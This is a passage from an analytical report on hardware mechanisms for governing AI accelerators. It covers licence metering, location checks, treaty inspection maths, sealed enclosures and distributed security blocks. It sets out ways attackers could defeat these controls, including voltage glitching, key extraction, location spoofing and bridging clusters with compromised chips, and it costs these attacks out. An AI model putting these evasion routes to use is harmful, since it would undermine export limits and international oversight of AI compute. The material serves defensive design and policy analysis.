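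Their judgement therefore supports separation as one layer for a developer that controls its own building. Separation offers less to a customer who rents accelerators from an operator they don't trust, because the operator provides the guards and the racks. TEE.fail showed how such an operator could bypass the GPU's root of trust. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for its 2028–2029 target, since manufacturers have to add these features before they finalise the chip's design.

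### Enforcing export and licence limits

A buyer who wants to evade a usage limit has the chip in their own building and can work on it unobserved. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence as a signed message that lets a chip do a fixed amount of work. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence contains its device number, and rejects any licence older than the last one it used. These checks stop forgery, sharing and reuse, but an attacker can still tamper with the meter that counts the work or with the circuit that slows the chip when the licence runs out. Both may lie outside the separated block, as the GA100's fuse controller did.

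Location checks depend more directly on the root of trust. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the signing key is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner who extracts the key can ship the accelerator elsewhere and leave a copy of the key in a permitted country to answer challenges. A well-protected separate key store would make this harder, because the key never has to leave it.

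Ansari cites a RAND report which found that the H100's security features, built for cloud customers who share hardware, do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack. O'Gara and colleagues similarly conclude that the designers of trusted execution environments in general did not plan for an untrusted operator who has the hardware and faces no inspections. Both assessments treat secure limits on exported chips as a research goal, and the GA100 unlocks support that caution.

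### Verifying agreements between states

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish a state that would spend heavily to cheat but fears discovery from one that doesn't care who finds out. A tamper-evident seal can deter only the first. In *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) similarly argue that whether tamper evidence is enough depends on its purpose. It is enough to verify what a state has done with its chips, but a binding promise about future use requires hardware that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can remove the controls.

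Ansari compares the tamper-evident approach to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check declared nuclear material. How well it would work for chips depends on how many chips a state has to alter. If a fraction *f* of the chips show signs of tampering and inspectors examine *m* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

If 1% of chips were altered, inspecting 300 would find at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. That chance would fall to 3% if only 10 chips in 100,000 were altered. Both figures assume that inspectors always recognise a tampered chip.

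O'Gara and colleagues describe how a state could use just a few compromised chips to evade a treaty that limited how many accelerators may work together. The state could train one model on several permitted clusters and use the compromised chips to carry averaged training updates between them. All the other chips would pass inspection, so inspectors would need to look at something besides the chips, such as the network traffic between clusters.

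A state could also destroy a few chips to read their keys and report them as broken. Inspectors could counter this by requiring the state to return every failed chip and checking its serial number against a registry.

### The case for one sealed enclosure

Designers disagree about where to put the circuit that enforces rules on an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design puts it in a separate "guarantee processor", which monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules. In the strictest version, the processor sits on the data path into and out of the accelerator, so the verifier does not have to trust what happens inside the accelerator. For example, the processor could replace the card's network controller. A secure enclosure around the hardware detects physical tampering.

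O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways to build such an enclosure. A mesh in the walls can sense cuts, or the system can fill the interior with radio waves and monitor changes in how they reflect. Another design derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so opening the walls makes the key unrecoverable even when the power is off. If a sensor detects an intrusion, the system can erase its keys, blow fuses or physically destroy the chip, for instance by igniting a thin reactive layer on its surface.

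The best argument for this design is that it protects much more than the root of trust, as a shield over the whole die does. It also covers the circuit board, so Kate would have had to get through the walls before connecting her board to the voltage regulator. Ansari adds that designers can spend their whole defensive budget on a single boundary.

The main weakness is that the whole design depends on that boundary and on one processor. An attacker who gets through the walls without setting off the alarm, or finds a bug in the processor's firmware, defeats it. Pry's software attack on the GA100 would have passed through an enclosure along with ordinary data. Power cables must also cross the walls, so an attacker could try to send a glitch along them unless the enclosure filters its supply.

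Cooling and repairs are practical obstacles, as with any sealed server, and so are false alarms. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years, a data centre with 10,000 enclosures would have about two a week, and each false alarm could permanently disable working accelerators.

Petrie and Aarne compare building the guarantee processor into the accelerator with adding it afterwards. Putting both on the same die makes the processor's signals harder to tamper with and means that thieves in the supply chain cannot divert accelerators before the processor is installed. But they estimate that new designs would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work to displace older accelerators from frontier AI development. A project that began in October 2026 would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding the processor to existing accelerators would be faster,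 but an attacker could detach it more easily, so the enclosure would have to hold the two together.

### The case for thousands of small checks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, takes the opposite approach by spreading the check across the accelerator's compute logic. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control an essential function, such as routing data, and stop it unless the block had a valid licence. The main aim is to stop a secret, well-funded group from unlocking 10,000 or more chips.

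Each block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. A valid licence raises the allowance. Each operation lowers it by one, and the block stops working when it reaches zero.

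Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would then take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari calls this budget tight, because resisting side-channel attacks and glitches takes extra circuitry. This is only partly right, because the main design stores no secret that power measurements could reveal, so it doesn't need masking. It would need glitch detectors, but even if they tripled the size of every block, the blocks would take up only 1.5% of the chip.

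The strongest argument for the design is that no single block controls whether the chip works, so an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Doing this with an ion beam could take thousands of precise edits per chip. Petrie also argues that the features on chips below 7 nanometres are too small for most common editing tools, although finer beams exist.

Redundancy gives less protection against voltage glitches than the number of blocks suggests. Suppose a glitch on the shared supply gives each of 10,000 blocks an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of accepting a false licence. If all the blocks had to fail in the same attempt, the attacker would practically never succeed. But a block that accepts a licence keeps its allowance while the chip has power, so the attacker can repeat the glitch until the last block fails. This takes an average of about:

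2,000 × (ln 10,000 + 0.58) ≈ 19,600 attempts

At one attempt per second, the attack would take less than five and a half hours. These figures are illustrative, and real glitches might also crash the chip or corrupt allowances the attacker has already gained. Petrie suggests that each block check its licence at a random moment, which would lower the chance of success per attempt, but successes would still accumulate. The proposed glitch detectors would be more effective, because they reset a block's allowance when they detect an attack. The design therefore depends heavily on those detectors, and on nobody finding a disturbance they miss.

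The main weakness is that, as Ansari notes, nobody has manufactured or attacked either these blocks or a flexHEG system. The blocks control whether a chip can be used but do not keep its data secret, so a properly licensed accelerator could still leak the weights in its memory.

Another drawback of storing no secret is that a block cannot prove which chip it belongs to. The owner of a licensed accelerator could leave it idle and request licences for a smuggled one, so the authoriser would control how many chips run but not which ones. One of Petrie's alternative blocks fixes this by including a unique block number in each request, so the licence works only on that block. Other variants store secret keys in antifuses to guard against future quantum computers, but this again gives attackers a secret to extract.

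Petrie worked on both designs and co-wrote O'Gara and colleagues' paper, so these sources are not fully independent. The designs are also compatible, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the possible protections for a chip with embedded blocks. Ansari prefers an enclosed processor for international verification, but for domestic rules, where operators cooperate, suggests adapting accelerators' existing performance counters.

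### How costs change with the number of chips

A simple formula shows why a protection can work well for one use and poorly for another. Let *F* be the cost of developing an attack, *c* the cost of repeating it on each chip and *n* the number of chips:

total cost = *F* + *n* × *c*

Suppose that *F* is $5 million and *c* is $2,000. Breaking one chip costs $5,002,000. Breaking 10,000 costs $25 million, or $2,500 each. The table shows how several changes would affect the average cost per chip. All the numbers are invented.

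| Situation | What changes | Cost per chip for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: each chip has its own key | – | $2,500 |
| All chips share one key | The attacker pays *c* only once | About $500 |
| Reading a unique key destroys a $30,000 chip | *c* rises to $32,000 | $32,500 |
| The chips use four different security designs | *F* rises to $20 million | $4,000 |
| The attacker has to restore a seal before each inspection, for $3,000 | *c* rises to $5,000 | $5,500 |

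Revocation reduces what the attacker gains. If a stolen identity key earns $50 a day, the attacker needs 50 days to recover the $2,500. If the manufacturer notices and revokes the key after 30 days, the attacker has earned only $1,500, for a net loss of $1,000. Inspection can have the same effect if inspectors confiscate altered chips. But revocation doesn't affect an owner who runs an unlocked chip privately.

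Someone stealing model weights may need to break only one device (*n* = 1), in which case unique keys hardly matter and the defender's main hope is to make *F* larger than the value of the weights. *c* matters more when an attacker wants to unlock a warehouse of restricted chips. Kate's method took between one and 48 hours per card, but the equipment could work unattended, so each additional card probably cost little.

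Publishing working instructions for an attack can also reduce *F* to almost nothing for later attackers. In this example, they pay $2,000 for the first chip instead of $5 million. Attackers have to pay for research again when a new chip generation comes out, provided the manufacturer has fixed the old weakness.

The bridge attack yields a large gain from a small number of compromised chips, *n*. If ten compromised chips are enough to join clusters with 10,000 accelerators in total, the attack costs $5.02 million, or about $500 per accelerator. Raising the cost per compromised chip, *c*, to $32,000 would add only $300,000 to the total.
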